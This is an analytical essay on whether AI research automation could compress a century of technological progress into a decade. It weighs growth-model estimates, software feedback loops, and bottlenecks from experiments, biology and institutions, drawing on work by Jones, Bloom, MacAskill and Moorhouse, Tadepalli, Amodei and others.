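One reason research might get harder is that people have more to learn before they can add anything. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones 2008) argues that because people are born knowing almost nothing and learn slowly, would-be inventors respond to growing knowledge by studying for longer or learning a narrower field. Longer study leaves less of a career for inventing, and narrower knowledge means that inventors need each other's help. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the first microprocessor but needed Federico Faggin's expertise to turn it into a working chip.

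Jones tested the idea on US patents:

- Inventors were getting older when they first patented something, by about 0.66 years per decade. (He could find ages for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample.)
- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by 1999.
- Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next.

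Teams were larger and inventors more specialized in fields with more accumulated knowledge, but the age at first invention was about the same in every field. Jones argues this is because few people would choose a field that took much longer to learn unless it paid better, so people in difficult fields specialize more instead. *Age and Great Invention* (2010) also found that the productive part of innovators' lives has been shrinking.

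A machine could avoid much of this burden. One program can study many fields, and its copies need no training of their own. A system that understood both computer architecture and circuit design could have done the work of Hoff, Mazor and Faggin without a team. But researchers leave some of what they know unwritten, and a machine would still have to learn it by working in a laboratory or with laboratory researchers.

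The fishing-out effect, the tendency for discoveries to get harder as people use up the easier ones, is a more serious problem for a machine. Jones says that the burden of knowledge may cause this effect or may be an additional obstacle. If the next discovery is harder only because people have more to learn first, a machine that has already learned the material may hardly be slowed. But if researchers must test a hundred compounds to find a good drug where ten used to be enough, the machine must test a hundred too, unless it can predict which ones will fail.

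Nobody has measured how much of the decline each cause explains, but a rough comparison suggests that the burden of knowledge does not explain all of it. Bloom and colleagues count spending on research, so extra years of study before a career begins do not directly enter their figures. Team size grew by 35% in 24 years, while research productivity falls about 3.6-fold over the same length of time if it halves every 13 years. Larger teams could therefore account for only part of the fall. The comparison leaves out any loss in the quality of ideas when each person knows less about neighbouring fields, so the burden of knowledge may explain a larger share.

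Several other causes may contribute. As a field expands, it may have to hire less talented people. Copying a good AI program would solve this problem. Companies may also spend more on research that protects their existing products, and they could use AI for the same purpose. When many researchers work in parallel, each added researcher contributes less, which is called the stepping-on-toes effect. This effect might be even worse for AI copies, since they are likely to have the same ideas.

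### Two fast projects

Research has sometimes gone very quickly when people gave one problem a lot of money and attention. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project, later known as the Manhattan Project, in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. At its peak, the project employed about 125,000 people. But Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received only about 4% of the nearly $2 billion spent on the project. More than 80% went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium.

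The project's leaders gained time by paying for several approaches at once. They did not know which way of enriching uranium would work best, so they built plants for three, and they also built reactors to make plutonium. Even so, the designers sometimes had to wait for material. In the spring of 1944, Los Alamos received its first samples of plutonium from a reactor, and the physicist Emilio Segrè's group found that its atoms split spontaneously too often for the planned gun-type bomb. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this possibility a year earlier, but nobody could measure the rate until a reactor had made the plutonium. The laboratory had to reorganize around a different design.

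The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which give cells instructions for making a viral protein, separate thinking from waiting more clearly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on about 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for their vaccine two days later. The rest of the timetable was:

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after the design |
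|---|---|---|
| Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 7 February | 25 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 63 |
| Large trial begins | 27 July | 196 |
| US regulators authorize the vaccine | 18 December | 340 |

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took two days to design, so designing it instantly would have made it available only two days sooner. The large trial enrolled about 30,000 people and compared how many caught the disease with and without the vaccine, so it could not finish until enough participants had fallen ill. Moderna started large-scale production before it had the results, but it still took all of 2021 to deliver roughly 800 million doses. A faster designer could have done little about most of these delays, although better predictions might have justified shorter trials.

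The two-day design also depended on much earlier work. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to modify mRNA so that it provokes a weaker immune reaction, and researchers studying a related coronavirus had learned how to hold the viral protein in the right shape. A machine might have done some of that thinking much sooner. The vaccine's history is therefore good evidence that trials and production would limit a fast researcher, but it does not show how quickly such a researcher could have learned what was known by January 2020.

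### When effort grows much faster than before

Both projects rapidly expanded research on one problem by taking trained people, money and equipment from other work. Research as a whole cannot grow like that and never has. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, US research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year from the 1930s onwards. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes almost 70 years, whereas Genewein and colleagues imagine artificial researchers achieving the same increase in a year or two.

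The history is good evidence of steep diminishing returns when human effort grows slowly, but a sudden increase could have quite different returns. Bloom and colleagues say that doubling research within a year might cause duplication and a shortage of talent that gradual growth would partly avoid. Their main calculations assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the ideas produced at a given moment, though they note that economists do not agree on the right figure. Slow growth also gave researchers time to run experiments, build better instruments and borrow discoveries from other fields. An 18-fold increase within a year would leave much less time for this, so the historical figures may overstate what it would achieve. But artificial researchers could all be as good as the best one, which is a reason the figures may understate the effect.

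## What growth models predict

Economists use growth models to work out what a sudden increase in research effort would do. Most models in this debate start from an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the technology already attained:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, g is its yearly growth rate, R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.75, the rate rises by only 68%. The exponent β (beta) measures the fishing-out effect. If β is 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts the rate of progress from the same effort to less than a fifth of what it was.

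If research effort grows at a steady yearly rate n, the growth rate of technology eventually settles at λn/β. With the values just given and effort growing at 4% a year, this rate is 1.25% a year. Progress therefore stays fast only if effort keeps growing fast. A research workforce that became ten times larger and then stopped growing would speed up progress at first, but the fishing-out effect would gradually slow it down.

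### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use this equation to argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much.

They first estimate how fast AI research effort could grow. In late 2022, the language model GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. From this they estimate that running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper every year. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these trends would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

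MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as growth 600 times faster, because a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%. The ratio is smaller when growth is measured by doubling time. AI effort would double about every 79 days and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort would double roughly 80 times as often.

Even this growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little of it. The calculation therefore covers the ten years after parity, when AI contributes as much research effort as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and think it could come well within one. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy. With these values, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold.

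The conservative scenario assumes that companies can no longer make training runs larger and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Software efficiency still improves 2.5-fold and computing power for running models doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold (10^7) in a decade. Technology would improve an estimated 50-fold over that decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year and rises about 10^14-fold in a decade.

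### The input trends in 2026

The tenfold yearly gain in efficiency now looks too high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, uses an estimate based on the prices of openly available models that get the same score on a test of graduate-level science. The computation needed to reach a given score fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). Combining this with three estimates from the training of AI models gives 2.5-fold a year.

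Part of the difference comes from counting some hardware progress twice. Better chips and better software both lower prices, and MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the fall in prices by the growth in computing power, which also reflects better chips. They also support the tenfold figure by arguing that running costs fall about as fast as "effective" training computation rises, which is about tenfold a year. But one of the two studies they cite for this implies that efficiency in running a model improves only with the square root of effective training computation, so a tenfold rise would improve efficiency 3.2 times, the same as the newer estimate.

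AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year with a 3.2-fold gain in efficiency, and about sixfold with a 2.5-fold gain. The trends that Genewein and colleagues use give about elevenfold growth. All three rates are well below 25-fold but above the fivefold growth in the conservative scenario.

The conservative scenario also requires about a thousand times as much computing power after ten years. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, better chips would provide about a 58-fold increase, and spending would have to rise about 18-fold to provide the rest. This rise in spending seems a more doubtful assumption than the one about software.

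The time horizon of AI systems has also grown faster since 2023 than the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse used. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Citing METR, an organization that tests AI systems, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that it doubled about every seven months. In METR's January 2026 figures, which Tadepalli uses, it doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. This is a reason to expect parity sooner, but it does not directly change how fast research effort would grow afterwards.

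### A worked example

The following arithmetic shows how much the result depends on λ. Set technology and research effort to 1 at the start, and call the present growth rate of technology g0. If research effort then grows at a continuous yearly rate n for T years, the idea production function gives:

A^β = 1 + β × g0 × (e^(λnT) − 1) ÷ (λn)

years of progress = ln(A) ÷ g0

If present progress is steady and research effort has been growing at 4% a year, βg0 must equal 0.04 × λ, which is 0.04 if λ is 1, 0.03 if λ is 0.75, and 0.02 if λ is 0.5.

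If research effort rises 10^7-fold in ten years, n is about 1.61. With λ = 1, A^β is about 248,000. The natural logarithm of 248,000 is 12.4, and dividing it by 0.04 gives about 310 years of progress. The table shows the years of progress in one decade for other cases.

| Rise in research effort over ten years | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (4% a year, as now) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
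| 10^4-fold | 152 | 126 | 83 |
| 10^7-fold | 310 | 280 | 219 |
| 10^14-fold | 696 | 660 | 586 |

With MacAskill and Moorhouse's parameters (λ = 0.75), a smooth 10^7-fold rise gives about 280 years of progress, slightly less than they report. The rise needed for a century of progress in a decade varies more with λ. It is about 900-fold with λ = 1, about 2,700-fold with λ = 0.75, and about 27,000-fold with λ = 0.5.

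Their figure of 600 is lower than 2,700 for two reasons. First, they assume that research effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, which immediately makes progress ten times faster, and then grows by 40% a year to keep it there. When effort rises smoothly, progress is slow in the early years, so effort must end much higher to make up for it. Second, they compound the 40% once a year, which gives a 29-fold rise over ten years. The equation requires continuous compounding, which gives a 55-fold rise. Correcting only the compounding raises their 600 to nearly 1,200, and also replacing the jump with a smooth rise brings it to 2,700.

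These corrections do little to weaken their conclusion, because a 10^7-fold rise in research effort far exceeds any of these requirements. Years of progress depend roughly on the logarithm of research effort, so at these levels each tenfold rise adds only about 50 years. Overestimating the rise a thousandfold would overstate progress by about 160 of the 310 years.

The shape of the equation is a more serious uncertainty. Bloom and colleagues fitted it to many decades of data in which US research effort rose 23-fold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse extend it to a ten million-fold rise in one decade. They also discuss an alternative suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which researchers do the easily divided work first and extra researchers become less and less useful. The rate of progress then grows with the logarithm of research effort. The ten million-fold rise would take yearly growth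 from 1.5% to 19.6% by the end of the decade. If effort rises smoothly, growth averages about 10.6%, which amounts to some 70 years of progress. That is less than a century even though this version leaves out the fishing-out effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under Trammell's alternative "the case no longer seems clear".

### The software feedback loop

The conservative scenario assumes that people and AI systems keep improving AI software at a fairly steady rate. In a software feedback loop, improvement speeds up because better software lets the same computers run more or better artificial researchers, which improve the software further.

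The idea production function also shows when such a loop accelerates. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

g = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is less than 1, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one requires, and progress slows.

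Many technologies help to improve themselves without setting off explosive growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers, including those designing the next photocopier, trips to the library, but the gain was far too small to sustain itself. The estimates for the whole US economy would also fail the test, since 0.75 divided by 2.4 is 0.31. An explosion in AI software therefore requires ideas to run out much more slowly in software than they usually do in other fields.

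Estimates of r for software are indeed higher, though they vary a lot. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and calculates 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI. The last figure is the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the yearly growth in staff at AI companies. But those companies also greatly increased the computing power they used for experiments. If some of the progress came from that, the calculation overstates the researchers' contribution, and the true r is lower.

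In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI takes over all AI research. If nothing else slows progress, its pace rises tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

In the simple equation above, with λ = 1, making progress ten times faster takes about a 130-fold gain in efficiency at the top of that range (r = 1.9), but a millionfold gain at the bottom (r = 1.2). There may be room for gains that large. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that, to learn, language models need 100,000 times as much computation as a person, and they think the best possible software would be far more efficient than the brain. But r would have to stay above 1 throughout, and nobody has measured it over gains nearly that large.

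MacAskill and Moorhouse give the loop about a 50% chance of accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the same odds for software alone, about 65% for a loop in which AI also designs better chips, and about 80% for one in which AI also helps to produce more of them. The loops involving chips would probably take longer to start, though, because companies need years to build chip factories.

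### Thorstad's objection and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these growth assumptions are implausible. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond people. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it:

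- Good ideas become harder to find. This is a feature of the problems, so machines would face it too, and even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.
- One process that nobody can speed up is enough to slow all the rest.
- Energy, money and the size of atoms limit how far hardware can improve.
- Intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

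Thorstad also finds the case for accelerating growth weak. For example, Bostrom supports it by assuming that computing capacity doubled every 18 months while the effort to improve it stayed about constant. But Bloom and colleagues found that the effort to improve chips rose 18-fold.

Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because the feedback loop also compounds. The exponent β already accounts for this growing difficulty, and progress still accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues take this approach and conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though they stress that the data are limited. Several estimates of r are close to 1, so neither side can be very confident.

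Whether performance grows linearly or exponentially depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one, so a linear rise in rating means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now such a measure. But it mainly covers software tasks, and by the estimate Tadepalli uses, more than half of its growth came from increased training computation.

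The claim that a century of progress could happen in a decade also assumes much less than the hypothesis Thorstad rejects. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario has no feedback loop and does not need machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad distinguishes the hypothesis he rejects from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. But his point about bottlenecks also applies to the claim about a century of progress in a decade.

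### Tasks that remain hard to automate

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed such bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, production consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. As machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks that still need people take up a growing share of the total cost and eventually determine how fast output can grow. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Thorstad draws on their work when he says that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can run faster and the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

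Tadepalli applies the same kind of model to AI research and derives a ceiling on research effort when AI can do only some of the tasks:

maximum rise in research effort = (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

α is the share of tasks AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If σ is 0, research needs all tasks in fixed proportions. The ceiling applies even with unlimited computing power, and it assumes that all human researchers move to the tasks AI cannot do. The table shows the ceiling for σ = 0 and for Tadepalli's main value, 0.61.

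| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum rise if σ = 0 | Maximum rise if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 134,000-fold |

If research in general works this way, the ceiling shows how much of it AI would have to automate to make a century of progress in a decade. With λ = 0.75, this requires a 2,700-fold rise in effort, so by the end of the decade AI would have to do at least 95% of research tasks if σ is 0.61, and at least 99.96% if σ is 0. MacAskill and Moorhouse start by assuming that AI can do almost all the thinking involved in research, so it matters a great deal how much is left for humans.

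An explosion does not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always need people, but a software feedback loop can still sustain itself if the share of such tasks shrinks fast enough. Software efficiency must also improve fast enough to provide more artificial researchers. Otherwise, each newly automated task spreads the same computing power more thinly.

Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a ratio that must be greater than 1. The best estimate is 3.45 for the spread of automation and 1.07 for efficiency. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew their inputs from published ranges, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The two requirements never held together when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but they did in 85% of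 simulations when it was in the fastest fifth.

The estimate for automation is large, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length, called its time horizon, and none above it. Tadepalli combines this assumption with the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests and infers that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. But some short research tasks are hard, such as deciding whether a surprising result is worth a year's work.

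Other models include the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of other research leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the equations becomes infinite. The simulation is best read as showing very rapid growth that some limit outside the model would eventually stop. In the model, bottlenecks do not change the result if automation spreads fast enough.

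In a review of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it alone.

### Computing power and experiments as inputs

So far, research effort has meant thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which research needs physical work and equipment:

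R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

C is thinking, and P is physical labour and equipment. The exponent on C, 0.7, comes from the share of US research spending that goes on labour. If P stays fixed while thinking rises 10^7-fold, research effort still rises about 79,000-fold, and the decade produces roughly 170 years of progress. The paper's final requirement for a century of progress in a decade is a 10,000-fold rise in thinking. The rise in the conservative scenario is a thousand times larger than that.

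That margin depends on the form of the equation, which sets σ between thinking and equipment at exactly 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If σ is 0.5 instead, with the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, research effort can never rise more than 3.3-fold while equipment stays fixed, however much thinking AI does. Even if research effort reached that ceiling on the first day, the decade would bring only about 18 years of progress. Holding equipment fixed is too pessimistic, because people would have strong reasons to build more. But the difference between 170 years and 18 comes entirely from σ, and the right value cannot be determined from research spending alone.

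In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research, where the main equipment is computers for experiments. In their model, if σ is above 1, artificial researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and the feedback loop accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually limits the researchers' progress. An explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

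They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how computing power per employee changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages. It rose so much that they estimated σ at 2.58, which favours a software explosion. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Because those models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages even as computation became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make a software explosion very unlikely.

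Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for the computing power used in research. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments that a company can run, so the data cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

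Chan and colleagues also regard the question as open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers have learned to extrapolate from very small ones, and AI systems might get better at it. Time could limit progress as much as computing power. A large training run can take three months or more, and if progress became ten times faster, the field would advance as much during a three-month run as it now does in two and a half years. Developers might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding ways to train new ones faster.

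Other fields have different bottlenecks. In a model by Benjamin Jones (2025), the speed-up in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields would advance unevenly, but point out that the slowest field does not limit the average. They think a century of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine did not advance at all. Such a decade could meet their definition without producing the cure for ageing on Bostrom's list.

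## Experiments and construction as limits on speed

Growth models treat experiments and equipment as quantities in an equation. The effect of a slow step is easier to see in a single project. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

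Here p is the share of the original time taken by the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work gets. If work that takes 90% of a research project's time became instant, the other 10% would take as long as before, so the project would go 10 times faster. If 50% became instant, it would go only twice as fast. Making 90% of a project 100 times faster speeds up the whole 9.2 times, and even an unlimited speedup of that part would only raise this to 10.

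The law describes how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. A laboratory that no longer spent time on analysis might run ten studies instead of one, and learn far more each year even though every study still took months. The computer scientist John Gustafson similarly observed in 1988 that people often use extra processors to tackle larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Slow steps therefore delay a particular technology, such as a cure for ageing, more than they slow research as a whole.

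### How much of research has to happen in order

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who work with AI. It treats a task as a series of decisions. The AI makes the routine ones, and a person makes the novel ones, where the AI cannot predict what the person wants. The person also divides up the work, checks the output and corrects mistakes. In the model, a better AI reduces the human work per decision, but each kind of human work still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

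Liang applies this to science by supposing that roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% consists of insights that have to come one after another, because each depends on understanding the one before. AI could then make science at most ten times faster. Liang points out that this matches an estimate for biology by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

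The match is weak evidence for either claim, since Liang assumed the 90% figure rather than measuring it. The limit would be fivefold if insight took up 20% of the work and a hundredfold if it took up 1%. Liang acknowledges that the simulations only work out the model's assumptions in numbers, so they cannot settle the matter either.

The tenfold limit also assumes that insights take as long as they do now. Liang concedes that a machine thinking 100 times faster than a researcher could get through a year of successive insights in a few days. If the routine work were also instant, the same formula would give a thousandfold speed-up. So the limit applies to people directing AI systems, or to many AI systems that each think at human speed, but not to the fast minds that Bostrom considers.

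Researchers may be able to pursue many breakthroughs at the same time. Amodei thinks that many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on each other. If he is right, only the steps within each line of research must happen in order.

Liang says the assumption most likely to fail is that the AI learns nothing while it works on a task. If novel decisions became rarer in inverse proportion to the time worked, the effort of instructing the AI would grow only logarithmically with the task's size. Going from a thousand decisions to a million would then double that effort instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

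The model leaves out physical experiments, a larger gap that Liang acknowledges. For a machine that thinks much faster than people, experiments would probably take up most of the time that discovery still requires.

### Waiting for cells and patients

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues include this waiting in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025). They divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and counted only one, carrying out the experiments, as physical. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. From the lower reports, they estimate that current AI could make both thinking and physical tasks about twice as fast. From the higher reports, they use 100 times for thinking tasks and 25 times for physical tasks as upper figures for future systems.

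The upper figures come from favourable cases. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a chemist who needs half a day for each. But it handled 16 samples at a time, so much of its gain came from running experiments in parallel. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that such gains in throughput are different from finishing a whole project sooner.

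They calculate the length of a project as follows:

total time = (time that AI can shorten ÷ speed-up) + time that nothing can shorten

The example project takes three years, with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth, and this wait is the same in every case. The table shows how many months the project would take in each case.

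| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

With both upper figures, the project becomes ten times faster, and the biological wait takes up five-sixths of the remaining time. Infinitely fast thought and robots would save only another 0.6 months. If all 12 laboratory months were spent waiting, as in a study that follows patients for a year, the project would become only about three times faster.

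Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, 52 of them spent on thinking tasks. If only those tasks had been instant, the projects would have taken 20 months, a 3.6-fold speed-up. This is a better guide than Liang's assumed 90%, although it relies on eight people's recollections of projects that were published in prominent journals.

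Most of the researchers doubted the highest speed-up figures. All seven who answered thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high for designing experiments, and seven of eight thought the same for producing hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for running experiments. One said that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time", and another had needed to wait three months after treatment to see how patients were doing.

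Some delays come mostly from institutions rather than biology. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, and in one study peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Hebenstreit and colleagues count publication as a thinking task, so a hundredfold speed-up in thinking would cut the 17 weeks to about a day. AI could probably review a paper that quickly, but journals would have to accept its judgment. All eight researchers considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit on progress.

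Hebenstreit and colleagues set aside the possibility of replacing experiments with simulations because they wanted to estimate how much AI could speed up present methods. Their figures therefore do not show the fastest that a superintelligence could do biology.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

Amodei, who used to be a biologist, starts from the idea that intelligence is one input among several. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that limit what more intelligence can achieve:

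- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery work at their own pace, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, ethics and habits rule out some actions and slow down others.
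- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Chaos severely limits how far ahead a system can be forecast. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise keep the forecast useful for only about ten more days. A superintelligence could measure better and calculate faster, but this would probably extend such a forecast by days rather than years.

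Amodei expects the limits other than physical law to loosen over time. AI would at first have to wait for animal experiments, but it might later develop cell cultures to answer the same questions faster. It could also help build instruments that collect the missing data.

Amodei's estimate for biology concerns a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took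 another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general. He therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times more often.

CRISPR is a good example of a discovery delayed by the lack of the right idea. But nobody knows how many ideas that looked just as promising in the 1980s would have failed after years of laboratory work. Researchers who make several major discoveries may have better equipment and more money than others, as well as more talent. A tenfold increase in discoveries would speed up medicine tenfold only if testing kept pace. Amodei calls his estimate a guess, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in high expectations.

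Amodei is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, which is at least as fast on average. His explanation is that experiments involve an unavoidable delay and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times, though they can run a great many in parallel. Researchers could therefore fit several rounds of experiments into ten years but very few into one.

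Amodei thinks that clinical trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, but mostly because the average new drug barely works. This is a strong argument, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. He thinks a very good drug could get through the whole process in about a year. But larger effects do not make late side effects appear sooner.

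Ageing is harder because its effects take decades to appear. Amodei suggests that researchers need biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that reliably show how fast someone is ageing, to judge a treatment without waiting for people to die. He lists a lifespan of 150 years among the possible results of the compressed century. He thinks uploading a human mind, another item on Bostrom's list, is almost certainly possible in principle but probably would not happen within the 5 to 10 years of his estimate.

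### Slow institutions

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less optimistic. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they point out that the yearly number of scientific papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. If something other than the number of papers limits progress, using AI to produce more papers will not speed it up, just as adding lanes to a highway does not help when traffic is waiting at a toll booth.

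One possible bottleneck is scientists' attention. They can read only so many papers, and when thousands appear, most stick to the well-known ones, so an unusual idea is less likely to be noticed. Another possible bottleneck is quality control. Narayanan and Kapoor report that even before generative AI, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

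They also worry that accurate predictions could let a wrong theory persist. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well because they kept adding small corrections. Similarly, in a 2025 experiment led by Keyon Vafa, an AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits became excellent at predicting orbits but did not learn the law of gravity behind them.

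A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay discusses AI systems like the language models of July 2025, while the people it criticizes are making predictions about very different systems. This objection is strongest against the argument about attention, because a superintelligence could read every paper, and unusual ideas would no longer depend on busy people noticing them. It is weaker against the argument about errors, because someone would still have to check the machine's results, which in much of science takes further experiments.

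Adoption may also be slow. In slides on AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan argues that adoption happens at human speed, which also limits innovation. He says developers have already used most of what the internet can teach AI, so further learning has to come from use. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. He compares AI adoption to the electrification of factories, where owners gained little from electric motors until they reorganized their buildings and work around them.

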